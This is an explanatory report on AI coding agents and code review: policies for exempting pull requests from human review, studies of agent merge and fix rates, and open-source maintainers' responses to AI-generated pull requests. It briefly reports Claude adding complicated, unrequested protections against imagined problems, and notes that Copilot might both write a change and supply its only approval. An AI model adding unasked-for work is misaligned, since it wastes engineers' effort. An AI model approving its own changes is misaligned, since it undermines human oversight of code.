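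Other companies report similarly clean records from small samples. Bates reports in *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)* that the marketing software company Customer.io had no production incidents in 500 AI-approved pull requests. The same formula gives an upper limit of 0.76%, or nearly four incidents per 500 pull requests. To lower that limit to 0.1%, a company would need more than 3,800 pull requests without an incident.

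### Where other companies draw the line

Companies have used different evidence to decide which pull requests to exempt from human review. Before writing its policy, the coding-agent company Ona spent two weeks noting which pull requests received only an approval from the human reviewer, according to Stark. Most were small changes that passed their tests and avoided sensitive code. The retailer Zalando based its classifier's rules on an analysis of its own incidents, and it exempts 33% of pull requests, according to VirtusLab's *Policy-based auto-approval*.

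Zalando's method seems sounder because an incident is a known failure, while a reviewer's silence may mean that the change was fine or that the reviewer missed something. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people missed most of the silent defects. But a list of past incidents won't include kinds of failure that haven't happened yet. Ona has a different strength in that it doesn't let engineers classify their own changes as low-risk.

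Exempting small changes from human review, as many teams would naturally do, can let dangerous ones through. Rewind's *Review is the bottleneck now* argues that size has almost nothing to do with risk. That overstates the point, since long diffs are harder to review, but its example shows the problem with a limit on size alone. A 12-line change that adds an index to a database table with 50 million rows can lock the table and take the whole service down, while a 3,000-line change that a program regenerates from a template may carry hardly any risk.

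Since September 2026, every GitHub Copilot code review has included an assessment of whether the pull request is ready to approve. The assessment is only advice unless a customer's administrator turns on Copilot's approvals, which then count towards the number required to merge. According to GitHub, administrators can restrict these approvals to certain file paths, and a new commit cancels an approval, as it would a person's.

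The shop could let Copilot approve changes to its help pages and nothing else. This rule is easy to understand and check, but it doesn't distinguish between kinds of change within a folder. If the shop added the folder that contains the refund code, Copilot could approve a wrong formula as well as a corrected comment. The announcement mentions no exception for pull requests by Copilot's own coding agent, so in a repository that requires one approval, Copilot might write a change and also supply the only approval.

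The approach planned for PyTorch, a widely used open-source machine learning library that began at Meta, is more conservative. PyTorch (2026) sets out a plan from May to build an open-source version of RADAR that would automatically approve only changes by maintainers who are already allowed to approve changes to the files concerned. This restriction limits the benefit, but it would prevent a stranger's agent from gaining an approval by writing a harmless-looking diff.

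The same plan keeps unreviewed AI-generated code out of PyTorch's main repository. The team tries such code in separate repositories, behind a human-designed interface, so that it can discard and rewrite the code if necessary. It would consider an exception for code that comes with a human-reviewed *verifier*, a program that checks the code's output. For the shop, a verifier might check that the refunds for an order never exceed what the customer paid. This check would have caught the extra penny on the three £20 items, but not the error with the coat and the scarf, where the wrong refunds add up to the right total.

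### Anthropic's internal practice

Anthropic merges too many changes for people to read them all, so it has had to decide what they should still read. It reported over 30,000 merges a day in September, compared with about 2,500 in May. The September figure seems to be a peak, since Anthropic's published chart shows 30,401 merges on the busiest day, 9 September, and about 17,000 a day at the start of the month. At 40 minutes per review, as estimated earlier from Google's figures, reviewing 30,000 changes would take 20,000 hours, a full day's work for 2,500 reviewers.

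In March 2026, Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reported that the company's AI reviewer ran on nearly every pull request and had raised the share with substantive review comments from 16% to 54%. The reviewer did not approve pull requests, because approval was "still a human call". By July, AI review was often the only review for the "outer layers" of Claude Code, Cat Wu told Willison (2026) in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*. She said that a designated owner still reviewed every change to the most critical parts by hand.

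Wu described how the team reduced human review over more than six months. At first, people reviewed everything. When the AI reviewer seemed to catch all the issues in certain files, the team stopped requiring human review there. After an incident, the team adds the pull request that caused it to a set of test cases, and any new version of the AI reviewer must do well on the whole set. The team also runs these tests before switching to a new model.

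The team cannot easily confirm that the AI reviewer catches everything. While people still read the files, the team can compare their findings with the AI's, but this does not reveal defects that both missed. Once people stop reading, the team learns what the reviewer missed only from incidents and complaints, and faults that nobody notices are never added to the test cases.

Wang (2026) writes in *How the Claude Code team does code review* that the team aims to minimize human review time without increasing reverts or incidents. This target leaves out the other purposes of review, such as spreading knowledge of the code. The team seems to accept that loss. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), Claude writes roughly 90% of the product's code, and nobody on the team has a complete picture of it.

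AI review also creates work. InfoQ mentions one pull request that went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, and an AI reviewer that spent most of its effort on existing code. When Anthropic built its new code storage system, skilled engineers had to stop Claude from adding complicated protection against problems that reviewers had imagined.

When fewer people review changes, more depends on tests, but running every test has become hard. Anthropic's *Agentic coding is straining CI* reports that the number of CI jobs rose 25-fold in six months. The company uses *test impact analysis* to identify the tests a change could affect and run only those. If the analysis overlooks a connection, as the agent overlooked the shop's settings file, it may skip the one test that would have failed.

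Anthropic gives its customers mixed advice. Its training material says that AI findings should neither approve nor block a pull request by themselves, and that a code owner must still approve it. But Anthropic's *The AI-Native SDLC playbook*, a guide to reorganising software development around agents, reserves human review for regulated and critical code. A customer could start with the first approach and move towards the second once its AI reviewer has a track record, roughly as the Claude Code team did.

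### The case for exempting low-risk changes

The best argument for exempting changes from human review is that the review accomplished little. At Vercel, most approvals came without a comment, and at the company that He and colleagues studied, people approved about half of all pull requests without comment before agents became common. Bugs can get through even when several people review a change. Tenki, which sells CI services, quotes Anthropic's report on a caching bug that got through multiple human and automated reviews, several kinds of tests and use by Anthropic's own staff.

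Exempting some changes from review also gives reviewers more time for the changes that need it, which shortens delays considerably when a team is near full capacity. The shop's team can review 10 pull requests a day and receives 9.5, so each takes two days on average. If a third of them skip review, as at Zalando, about 6.3 remain and the average time falls to just over a quarter of a day. The real gain would be smaller, because the exempt changes are probably the quickest to review. Reviewers would still reach the refund fix sooner and feel less pressure to skim it.

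A written rule is easier to test and improve than a habit. For example, RADAR can suspend a runbook after an incident, and Vercel can run its classifier on past mistakes.

### The case against

The published evidence mostly shows that companies can identify safe changes, not that those changes were safe to merge without human review. The most serious failures are the hardest to rule out. If one exempt change in 10,000 exposed customers' data, a trial with 671 pull requests would have less than a 7% chance of including one. A company that merged 15,000 exempt changes a day would average one or two such failures daily.

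A low rate of failures per merge can hide a growing total, which is what customers experience. *30 to 70 PRs a Day*, from Honeycomb, which makes software for monitoring other software, reports that the company's merges on the busiest weekdays rose from about 30 to 74 as AI came to write most new code. Incidents grew roughly in proportion.

Automated mistakes also repeat. If a human reviewer misses a fault in one diff, a colleague may catch the same fault in the next. But if a runbook contains an error and the AI reviewer has the same misunderstanding, the system can approve that error up to 2,000 times in a day.

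The exemption tends to grow because each month without an incident gives people a reason to loosen the limit. Meta moved its limit from P25 to P50, and Anthropic's AI reviewer went from approving nothing to being the only reviewer of some code within about four months. Each step may be reasonable, but as fewer people read the code and notice its faults, there is less evidence to judge by. Adams and colleagues mention another drawback, the loss of knowledge that reviewers gain by reading code. They consider the trade-off favourable so far and cite a network analysis, but do not give its results.

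None of this is a good reason to have a person approve every corrected spelling or generated file. The objection is much stronger for changes to what a program does, such as the functional changes that RADAR's AI reviewer may pass, because their faults can go unnoticed for months. A company can keep the exemption and still check such changes by drawing a random sample of exempt changes each week and paying somebody to examine them, with enough time to run the code and try awkward cases. If the company examined 300 and found no faults, the formula from Vercel's trial would put the share of exempt changes with faults detectable this way below about 1.3%.

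## What happens to agent pull requests before and after merging

The revert rates Meta and Vercel publish cover only changes the companies had already classified as low-risk. Public GitHub repositories give a wider view because anyone can see whether a project merged a pull request and look for later fixes to it. Most research on agent pull requests does this with a single dataset, AIDev.

### The dataset behind most of the research

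*AIDev* (2026) describes a collection of 932,791 pull requests that coding agents opened in 116,211 repositories. Many studies use only the 33,596 from projects with at least 100 stars, since this part also includes the diffs and review comments. (GitHub users star projects they like, so stars are a rough measure of popularity.)

The dataset identifies agents by traces such as a bot account, a label or a signature in a commit, according to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026). For example, Devin has its own account, Codex's branch names begin with "codex/", and Claude Code adds itself to commits as a co-author. The dataset misses an agent's work if the user turns the signature off or copies the code into an ordinary commit. It also excludes private repositories, agents other than the five it tracks, and attempts that developers discarded before opening a pull request.

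Codex opened 65% of the agent pull requests in the popular projects, Copilot 15%, Devin 14%, Cursor 5% and Claude Code 1%, so results that pool all the agents mostly reflect Codex.

The data behind this result are also old. The agent pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025, and the human ones used for comparison from January to June 2025, according to *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026). The data end about eleven weeks after Codex was released. The figures reflect how developers received the first generation of agents and are a poor guide to how well current ones write code. Researchers still use the data. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026), from October, took its 465 pull requests from AIDev. Of the studies below that track what projects did with agents' code, only two go beyond August 2025, one to November 2025 and the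 other to May 2026.

### How many pull requests projects accept

*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) is one of the earliest and most careful comparisons of acceptance. The researchers searched GitHub for pull requests labelled "Generated with Claude Code" in the nine weeks after the product's release in February 2025. They kept 567 from 157 projects and compared them with 567 human pull requests by the same authors in the same projects.

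The projects merged 83.8% of the agent pull requests and 91.0% of the human ones. Among the merged pull requests, 54.9% of the agent ones and 58.5% of the human ones needed no further commits. The projects therefore merged 46% of all the agent pull requests as submitted, compared with 53% of the human ones.

Matching by author is a good design because maintainers tend to be kinder to people they know. But the figures therefore describe developers who already had a record of getting code into the project, and a stranger's agent would probably do worse.

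The "unmodified" figure is an imperfect measure of how much correction the agent's work needed. Claude Code runs on the developer's own machine, so someone could spend an hour correcting its work before opening the pull request, and the change would still count as unmodified. A pull request could also count as modified when the second commit only added a paragraph of documentation. Many revisions were more serious, though. Watanabe and colleagues classified the revisions to agent pull requests and found bug fixes in 47.7% of them.

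### Why projects close the others

Agent pull requests are often closed without a clear failure by the agent. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read 353 rejected pull requests from AIDev projects with at least 500 stars. They found a clear failure by the agent in 126 (35.7%), where tests or other checks failed or a reviewer said that the change didn't work. Another 110 (31.2%) were closed for workflow reasons, such as duplicating other work, going stale or being only trial runs. The remaining 117 (33.1%) had no visible reason for rejection.

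Agents clearly failed in 35.7% of the rejected pull requests, but this is a minimum because some rejections had no visible reason. The share would be 69% if all of those were failures, and it is 53% among the 236 rejections with a visible reason. The study is therefore good evidence that a rejection rate overstates how often agents fail, but it doesn't show that failure is a minor cause of rejection.

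Unexplained rejections were even more common in the study by Watanabe and colleagues, where 59 of the 92 rejected agent pull requests had no explanation. In 11 of the others, the project had solved the problem another way. Another five were opened only to trigger automatic checks and had done so before they were closed.

Some failures are probably avoidable. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes* (Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh, 2026) recommends giving the agent hints about which approach to take, telling it which approaches to avoid, and explaining how to check the result in CI.

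### Comparing one agent with another

Merge rates differ widely between agents, but the ranking depends on how the rates are calculated. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, collected pull requests up to November 2025 from popular Python projects. The first two columns below come from their data, and the second is adjusted for differences between projects. The last column comes from the 364 merged pull requests that Peralta and colleagues inspected. It counts those in which a reviewer's feedback led to revisions or a reviewer added commits.

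| Agent | Raw merge rate | Adjusted merge rate | Merges with visible reviewer involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 79% | 84% | 0 of 8 |
| Codex | 91% | 74% | 1 of 167 |
| Cursor | 55% | 64% | 1 of 33 |
| Copilot | 70% | 60% | 29 of 49 |
| Devin | 38% | 43% | 25 of 107 |

Codex has the highest raw merge rate, but Claude Code ranks first after adjustment, probably because Codex did much of its work in projects that merge almost everything. The adjusted gap between them is small enough to be due to chance. Human pull requests in the same projects had a merge rate of about 85%.

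The design of each product also affects its merge rate. *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild* (Popescu, Gros and colleagues, 2026) points out that Copilot can open a draft pull request on its own, whereas Codex opens one only after its user agrees. A Codex user can discard useless work before it becomes a pull request, but if Copilot has already opened one, its rejection counts against Copilot's merge rate. Two equally good agents could therefore have very different merge rates.

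Coding agents also differ in the work they do. In *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026), bug fixes made up 40% of Copilot's pull requests and 20% of Codex's, while new features made up 33% of Copilot's and 46% of Codex's. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that projects merged changes to documentation and build settings more readily than changes that required a broad understanding of the program.

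Depending on the kind of project, agents can even have higher merge rates than people. Claude Code and Codex did in the sample that Popescu and colleagues collected from June to August 2025. But 75% of Codex's pull requests and 52% of Claude Code's were in repositories with no stars, compared with 41% of the human ones. Many such repositories belong to one person, who sets the task and merges the result, with or without reading it.

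### What a merge can tell us

A merge shows that somebody with permission accepted the change. If the shop's second developer had been on holiday, a colleague could have merged the wrong refund formula with all its tests passing, and it would have counted as a success in every study above.

Even careful reviewers disagree about what to accept. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three open-source projects judged 296 AI-generated pull requests and, as a check, 47 human changes that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of the human changes. The decisions were hypothetical, and the projects' standards may have changed since the original merges. Still, if about a third of merged changes would fail a second review, a difference of a few percentage points between two merge rates is weak evidence of whose code is better.

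Many agent pull requests are merged with no visible judgement. Peralta and colleagues found no sign of feedback or correction in 79% of the merged agent pull requests they inspected. In Popescu and colleagues' sample, half of Codex's merged pull requests were merged within 30 seconds of opening, while the median for human pull requests was about 24 minutes.

### How often merged changes need fixing

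A better measure of quality is whether anyone has to repair the change after the merge. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) followed 6,774 merged agent pull requests from AIDev and 5,044 merged human ones from the same projects.

The researchers first looked for candidate fixes, which were later pull requests that merged within 30 days, were labeled as bug fixes, and changed at least one of the same files. Two of the researchers then read a sample of the pairs to decide whether the later change repaired something the earlier one had introduced, and a language model classified the rest. When one of the researchers rechecked a sample of the model's classifications, 90% of the fixes it had identified were real.

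Of the agent merges that the researchers could follow for a full 30 days, 22.9% had a candidate fix, but this second step verified a fix for only 4.5%. Blaming every change for the next bug fix in the same file would have overstated the problem about fivefold.

In the period covered by both the agent and human data, 74 of 2,012 agent merges (3.68%) and 95 of 4,063 human merges (2.34%) had a verified fix. Within the same project, the estimated odds of needing one were 1.62 times as high for agent merges as for human merges.

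Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so the 2.34% probability that a human merge needs a fix within a month is odds of 0.0240. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 1.62 gives odds of 0.0388 for agent merges, or a probability of 3.7%. About 23 of every 1,000 human merges and 37 of every 1,000 agent merges would therefore need a fix within a month, a difference of 14. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.10 to 2.39, so the difference could be as small as 2 or as large as 31.

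Both rates are minimums, because a repair that came after more than 30 days or in a different file would not have counted.

Another limitation is that the ratio of 1.62 must describe mainly Devin and the first two weeks of Codex. The shared period ends on 28 June 2025 and each merge needs 30 days of follow-up, so the last eligible merges date from late May. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025), which introduced AIDev, dates Codex's release to 16 May. Only four of Cursor's merges qualified, and none of Copilot's had a verified fix.

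### Who makes the fixes

Over the whole period, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found 263 verified fixes to agent merges. The agent behind the original merge opened 69.6% of these fixes, people opened 27.4%, and other agents opened 3.0%. People opened 89.1% of the fixes to human merges.

"The same agent" here means the same product, possibly in a new session for a different user. The figure is based on who submitted the repair, not who noticed the fault. A developer who sees a wrong refund and tells Codex to correct it has done the hardest part of the work, but the study counts the fix as Codex's.

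Easier repairs could also explain some of the gap between agents and people. A developer who can have a small fault corrected by typing one sentence may bother to do it, while one who has to write the correction by hand may leave it for months. Agents would then have a higher fix rate even if their code had no more faults.

Fixes were hard to predict at the time of merging, when agent pull requests that later needed one had similar review times and numbers of comments to the others. The clearest warning sign was the number of commits. Within a project, a pull request with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of a later fix, which would raise a 4% chance to about 20%. A pull request with many commits probably deserves a closer look, although most of these had only a few.

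### Whether agents' code lasts

Popescu and colleagues examined 1,560 commits from each of five agents and 1,560 from people, all in merged pull requests. After three days, one week and three weeks, they measured *survival*, the share of added lines that remained unchanged, and *churn*, the share of lines in the same files that later commits added or altered.

Human code had less churn and lasted slightly longer at every interval, with a Cliff's delta for survival between 0.05 and 0.14. A value of 0.14 means that a randomly chosen human commit survives better than a randomly chosen agent commit about 57% of the time, leaving ties aside. Differences in churn and deletion went up to 0.29.

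Developers building a new program will change recent code whoever wrote it, so rewriting isn't always a sign of bad code. Claude Code had particularly high churn, but its pull requests were also larger, with a median of 376 changed lines in the wider sample, compared with about 60 for people. Popescu and colleagues did not sort the rewrites by purpose, so we can't tell from their data which were repairs and which were new ideas.

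In the most recent study, *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) tracked the lines that agents and people added to 182 projects between May 2025 and May 2026. When somebody later changed or removed a line, they identified the commit that did so and classified its purpose.

After adjustment for project and file type, agents' and people's lines did not differ significantly in how often they changed overall. But agents' lines had corrective changes, mostly bug fixes, at a 49% higher rate (confidence interval 5% to 112%). Within 180 days, bug-fixing commits had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's. Not all of those lines were faulty, because a bug fix often changes sound code around the error, but this should affect both groups.

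### Security and upkeep

Xia and Miller also ran two automatic scanners on the files that each commit changed. For the same amount of source code, agents' commits introduced 14% more security warnings than people's, and 51% more of the most serious kind. Warnings about vulnerable dependencies were 10% more frequent in agents' commits, and serious ones were 15% more frequent. The scanners apply general rules, and some of their warnings are false alarms. The scans that GitHub added to Copilot in October 2025 should have stopped some of the real problems before anyone merged them.

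When agents' share of a project's code was ten percentage points higher, the odds that a commit in the following month was a fix were about 8% higher. This was also true of commits by human developers, so the increase did not come only from agents fixing their own code.

Xia and Miller found that in projects that merged more pull requests without review, later commits changed agents' lines more often relative to people's. Each additional ten percentage points of unreviewed merges was associated with about 6% more of this rework. This is weak evidence that review prevents rework. The result only just reached statistical significance, and together, the six project characteristics they examined explained 6% of the variation between projects. Teams that skip review may also be careless in other ways.

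### Evidence that agents introduce no more bugs

Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged agent pull requests with 2,275 merged human ones from the same projects and periods. The agent pull requests introduced bugs about as often as the human ones, or slightly less often.

Their method, SZZ, searches for commits with words such as "fix" or "crash" in their messages. It then traces the lines these commits changed back to the earlier commit that last changed them, and flags that commit as the source of the bug. The researchers cite an earlier test of the same software in which only 39% of the flagged commits had introduced a bug.

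Errors on this scale can hide a real difference. Suppose 4% of human pull requests and 6% of agent ones introduce a bug, and the software wrongly blames another 8% of each. The observed rates would be 12% and 14%, so the agent rate would appear to be one sixth higher than the human rate when it is actually one half higher. Such errors don't explain why agents did better, but the difference was tiny and statistically significant in only one of the four periods studied.

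The study that verified each fix deserves more weight. Together with Xia and Miller's results, it suggests that agents' code up to early 2026 needed correcting roughly one and a half times as often as people's, though the rate was low for both. He et al. found no rise in the share of reverts at the company they followed, but reverts are a rougher measure. It is unknown whether newer models have closed the gap, because Xia and Miller combine results from a whole year of agents and their data end in May 2026.

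### What else could explain the difference

Agents' code may need more fixes because of the work people give them. For example, developers may assign agents neglected parts of the code where anyone would make mistakes. But agents also do more work that seldom breaks a program, which should make them look safer than they are. In the sample by Watanabe and colleagues, 18.8% of agent pull requests involved tests, compared with 4.5% of human ones, and agents also wrote more documentation. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared merges within the same project, which removes differences between projects but not between tasks. Xia and Miller also adjusted for the type of file, but not for the difficulty of the work.

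Mistaken labels probably make the gap between agent and human pull requests look smaller. If unlabelled agents had written a fifth of the "human" pull requests in the follow-up study, and these needed fixes at the agents' rate of 3.68%, the rate for the genuinely human ones would be 2.0%. Agent pull requests would then need fixes 1.8 times as often as human ones, instead of 1.6 times. Pull requests labelled as agent work can also include human work. Excluding Codex, whose commits carry no signature, only 54% of the merged agent pull requests consisted entirely of commits that the researchers could attribute to an agent. People had probably corrected many of the others before the merge, which would lower the agents' measured fix rate.

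The hardest problem is that the agent's user may also merge the change. Codex's median of 30 seconds leaves almost no time for anyone else to read it. Some users had probably read it beforehand, as Popescu and colleagues suggest, but then the merge only confirms a decision they had already made. If users merge their own agents' changes, a high merge rate would be unsurprising, and a high fix rate might come from the lack of a second reader as much as from the agent. GitHub records which account merged each pull request, so researchers could test this by comparing agent and human changes merged by someone other than the author or the agent's user.

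## How open-source maintainers handle unsolicited agent pull requests

Outsiders don't have permission to change an open-source project's repository, so when an outsider's agent opens a pull request, the outsider can't merge it. The maintainers, who look after the project, decide whether to merge it. But they often know nothing about the sender, and many are unpaid.

Suppose the online shop publishes its refund code as an open-source library, and a stranger's agent submits the formula that splits discounts equally. An employee who submitted that change could explain it and would probably still work there when customers complained about their refunds. The stranger has no manager at the shop, may never have used the library and can ignore questions. In *Rethinking the AI-Tool Use Policy for the agentic era*, a discussion on the software company Modular's forum, an outside contributor writes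 that contributors own their code only until it is merged and that any later help is voluntary.

Maintainers used to treat the effort behind a pull request as a sign of commitment. A stranger had to learn the code, build the program and write the change, and few people did that for software they didn't care about. The lead maintainer of Pydantic AI, a toolkit for building agents, writes on Pydantic's site that contributors once put more effort into a pull request than he put into reviewing it, and that agents have reversed this. By January he was receiving over 40 notifications a day. Two thirds were pull requests, many of them for issues that already had an open pull request.

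Some people may submit agent pull requests mainly to get credit for contributing. GitHub shows contributions on users' profiles, and recruiters look at them. Neil (2026), in *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*, suspects that many contributors ask Claude to find interesting projects, find faults in them and submit the fixes. He admits that this suspicion is cynical, and nobody has measured how common the practice is.

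### Apache DataFusion's autumn

Andrew Lamb helps maintain Apache DataFusion, an open-source engine for querying data. In *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, Lamb (2026) reports that the project had about 300 open pull requests in the summer and 500 by mid-October. If the increase began at the start of September, contributors were opening four or five more a day than the maintainers closed. The monthly number of accounts sending their first pull request more than tripled from June to October. One account opened 12 pull requests in under three hours.

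*My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* (Lamb, 2026) explains why Lamb stopped reviewing every newcomer's pull request. He used to do so because he believed that someone who had taken the trouble to learn the project deserved a reply. But his comments often got what looked like unedited AI responses within minutes, so he learned little and doubted that the contributors learned more. Meanwhile, long-standing contributors often waited weeks for him to review their work.

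The clearest improvement came when DataFusion's maintainers changed the workflow to run tests in each contributor's *fork*, a personal copy of the repository, using that person's allowance. Before that, DataFusion had run CI for every contributor on capacity provided through the Apache Software Foundation, and on some days in the autumn jobs took more than seven hours to start. After the change, CI on the main repository went back to taking minutes.

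Reviewers' time was harder to protect. The project now limits contributors without write access to three open pull requests at a time, not counting drafts, and declines work from fully autonomous agents. A script labels "prolific authors" who probably put little effort into each change. Maintainers also close pull requests much sooner if the author leaves comments unanswered or pastes in an agent's replies.

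Lamb also reviews changes that others have already approved, because some maintainers seem to approve whatever a coding agent has approved. He asked one author to read the code's long comments and rewrite them in their own words, and the change shrank from 1,526 added lines to 1,164. Another change, which was hard to verify, shrank from more than 1,200 lines to 191. He and his colleagues also halted a series of patches, from different authors, to the code that handles subqueries (queries inside other queries). Each patch handled one more special case and introduced bugs that gave wrong results, so the team is now working on a general design.

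Lamb picked these examples because they went well, and he gives no figures for defects or review time before and after the changes. The number of open pull requests was still climbing on 1 December. A limit of three per person can't do much about a rise that comes from more people, because 200 newcomers who send one pull request each would all stay under it.

### What maintainers flag as slop

Maintainers call low-value AI output that arrives in bulk "AI slop". Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, searched 10,000 popular repositories for pull requests whose titles or labels used that term or a similar one. They found 1,786, of which contributors opened 62 in January 2026 and 335 in July. All 1,786 came from only 76 repositories, and two projects accounted for 42% of them. The other 9,924 repositories may also have received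 slop, because the count misses projects that close such pull requests without labelling them.

The median flagged pull request changed 37 lines in two files, and two thirds of flagged pull requests linked to a related issue. The typical one looked like an ordinary fix, so a rule against very large diffs would have missed it.

Maintainers and bots closed nearly all of these pull requests without merging them, half of them within about six hours. The closure rate is weak evidence of code quality, because the person who applied the label had already decided against the pull request. Maintainers gave no reason in 439 cases, and in another 117 their only reason was that the change looked AI-generated. They rejected 76 for duplicating another pull request and 42 because they didn't build, and these reasons are easier to check.

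Only 4.1% of the contributors whose pull requests were labelled slop protested. Raskin and colleagues take this as some reassurance that maintainers were not mislabelling beginners' work, but a beginner whose first contribution is called slop may leave without protesting.

### What projects ask of contributors

Many projects have written rules on AI contributions so that they don't have to argue each case. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) found AI policies in 245 of GitHub's 2,000 most popular active repositories and added those of 36 well-known projects and organisations. Of the 281 policies, 83.3% allow or encourage AI-written code and 14.9% forbid it. Most of the 2,000 repositories apparently have no written AI policy, though the search could have missed some.

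Some bans are very broad. The Zig programming language project refuses anything a language model has generated, including prose as well as code. The yt-dlp video downloader project prohibits AI tools for every kind of contribution.

Most policies instead call for a person who understands the change. Two thirds require a high level of human involvement, such as reviewing and testing the code and answering questions about it. In its sample statements for contributors, the data-storage project Icechunk accepts a first draft by an agent if the contributor has reviewed it thoroughly and understands it, but rejects "This is what Claude came up with." At the other extreme, Gemini Voyager's policy, quoted by Hora and colleagues, tells contributors that they needn't understand every line.

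Projects are stricter about AI-written conversation than about AI-written code. Among the policies that Hora and colleagues read, 27.8% forbid AI-written comments and replies, while 13.9% permit them. Even a project that accepts AI-written code has a reason to want replies from the contributor. A maintainer who asks why the code splits a discount equally wants to find out whether the contributor knows, and an agent's answer could be correct without showing that. Some projects make an exception for translation, which matters to contributors who don't write English easily.

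About half of the policies (48.8%) require contributors to disclose their use of AI, but the rules vary. Deno, which runs JavaScript programs, asks for a note in the pull request's description and rejects changes if it suspects undisclosed use. Under Python's policy, disclosure is appreciated but not required. The data-streaming system Apache Kafka asks for a line in the commit message such as "Co-Authored-By", while the Python library Requests tells contributors to remove AI co-author lines and take ownership of every line of code. An agent that automatically adds its name therefore follows Kafka's rule but breaks the one for Requests. Removing these lines also hides agents' work from datasets such as AIDev, which partly rely on them.

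The most common penalties for ignoring the rules are a closed pull request and a ban. The maintainers of Ghostty, a terminal program, put people who submit bad, clearly AI-generated work on a public list. This blocks them from contributing again, and other projects can use the list too. The policy of llama.cpp, which runs language models on ordinary computers, includes an instruction for autonomous agents to remove the project from their list of targets, but this works only if an agent reads the policy and obeys it.

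### Who signs for a patch to the Linux kernel

The Linux kernel project already held contributors accountable through a "Signed-off-by" line on each patch. With this line, the contributor certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin, a statement that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence. The project's *AI Coding Assistants* says that agents must not add the line, because only a human can legally certify the statement. The person who submits the patch must review all the AI-generated code, check its licensing, add their own "Signed-off-by" line and take full responsibility for the code.

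If an assistant finds a bug, it should normally try to reproduce it, write and test a fix, and state anything it couldn't test. It isn't allowed to send the patch or the report itself. A signature doesn't prove that the signer read the code, but it prevents a contributor from saying later that the patch was the agent's.

Disclosure caused more disagreement among kernel developers. The original rule required an "Assisted-by" line naming the agent and model. In July 2026, Corbet (2026) circulated a proposal, *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, to shorten this to "Assisted-by: LLM", arguing that model names gave companies free advertising and were of little use to reviewers. He mentioned that at least one maintainer was deleting the lines before applying patches. In the discussion, Brauner (2026), who wrote the shorter version, suggested dropping the kernel-wide requirement so that each part of the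 kernel could set its own rule. The kernel project has since dropped the model names, according to Hora and colleagues.

Zig would refuse the same patch no matter how carefully its sender had read it, and Requests would accept it only without the AI co-author line. Fedora, which distributes a version of Linux, has a policy closer to the kernel's. *AI-Assisted Contributions Policy* (Brooks, 2025) always makes the contributor the author, who vouches for the quality, licensing and usefulness of the work. But Fedora requires disclosure only when an AI tool produced a significant part of the contribution.

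### The controls GitHub added in 2026

For most of GitHub's history, a public project could not turn off pull requests. In February, GitHub (2026) added settings to disable them or to let only people the project has chosen (*collaborators*) open them.

A less drastic option followed on 17 June, when GitHub (2026) let maintainers limit how many open pull requests each person without write access may have. Drafts don't count, and maintainers can exempt people they trust. Pull requests that an agent opens count towards its user's limit, according to GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*. In *GitHub supports limiting open PRs per user*, Choinière (2026) told fellow maintainers of the mapping software GRASS that the limit can be anything from 1 to 1,000. He exempted nobody, so that the limit would still apply if someone hijacked a regular contributor's account.

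In August, GitHub let organisations apply its pull request limits to all their repositories at once (*Set pull request limits at the organization level*, 2026). Since 28 October, maintainers have also been able to automatically exempt people whose accounts are old enough or who have had enough pull requests merged in the repository, according to *Open Source Triages AI Slop by Sender, Not Code, and Newcomers Pay* (2026), an AI-generated article in Pipeline Mag.

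Nicholas Tindle, who works on the agent project AutoGPT, told GitHub that the limit had made his team want to review pull requests again. However, GitHub chose which maintainers to quote and has published no figures on what the limits achieve. The limits count only pull requests that are currently open, so contributors can open more once earlier ones are closed. They also apply to one repository or organisation at a time, so someone could have hundreds of pull requests open across unrelated projects without breaking any project's limit. GitHub says it is exploring controls that work across repositories. In the sample that Raskin and colleagues studied, the median author had opened one flagged pull request, so a limit would not have stopped most of those authors.

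Another change protects projects' passwords and keys. Some projects start workflows with a trigger called `pull_request_target`, which gives the workflows access to these secrets. If a workflow then runs code from a stranger's fork, that code can steal them. GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026) announced that public repositories would block the trigger unless their administrators allowed it.

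### How open to stay

In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, Miguel de Icaza (2026), who maintains the terminal library SwiftTerm, makes a good case for accepting agents' work. He estimates that AI plays some part in 80% of the pull requests he receives. The early AI fixes he saw in people's forks patched symptoms and weren't worth merging, but over the past year AI fixes have mostly been "in the right ballpark". Users who once sent only a bug report, which he might not find an evening to work on, now send a fix as well. He runs AI reviews on each fix before reading it closely, and if the author of an important one stops responding, he finishes it himself.

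De Icaza and Lamb disagree less than their conclusions suggest. De Icaza values these pull requests because each comes from someone who ran into a real problem while using the library. Lamb now reviews pull requests from users first, for much the same reason. But many of DataFusion's pull requests don't seem to come from users, and Lamb has to spend time on each one to find out whether it does.

Strict rules on AI can also keep good code out. De Icaza submitted a small fix to the game engine Godot that his team had already tested in production, and said that he had used AI. The maintainers rejected it under the project's AI rules, though they might have merged the same fix from a contributor who lied about using AI. The fix is one of 60 to 80 improvements his team has made to its own copy of Godot, and he says teams like his now keep such work to themselves.

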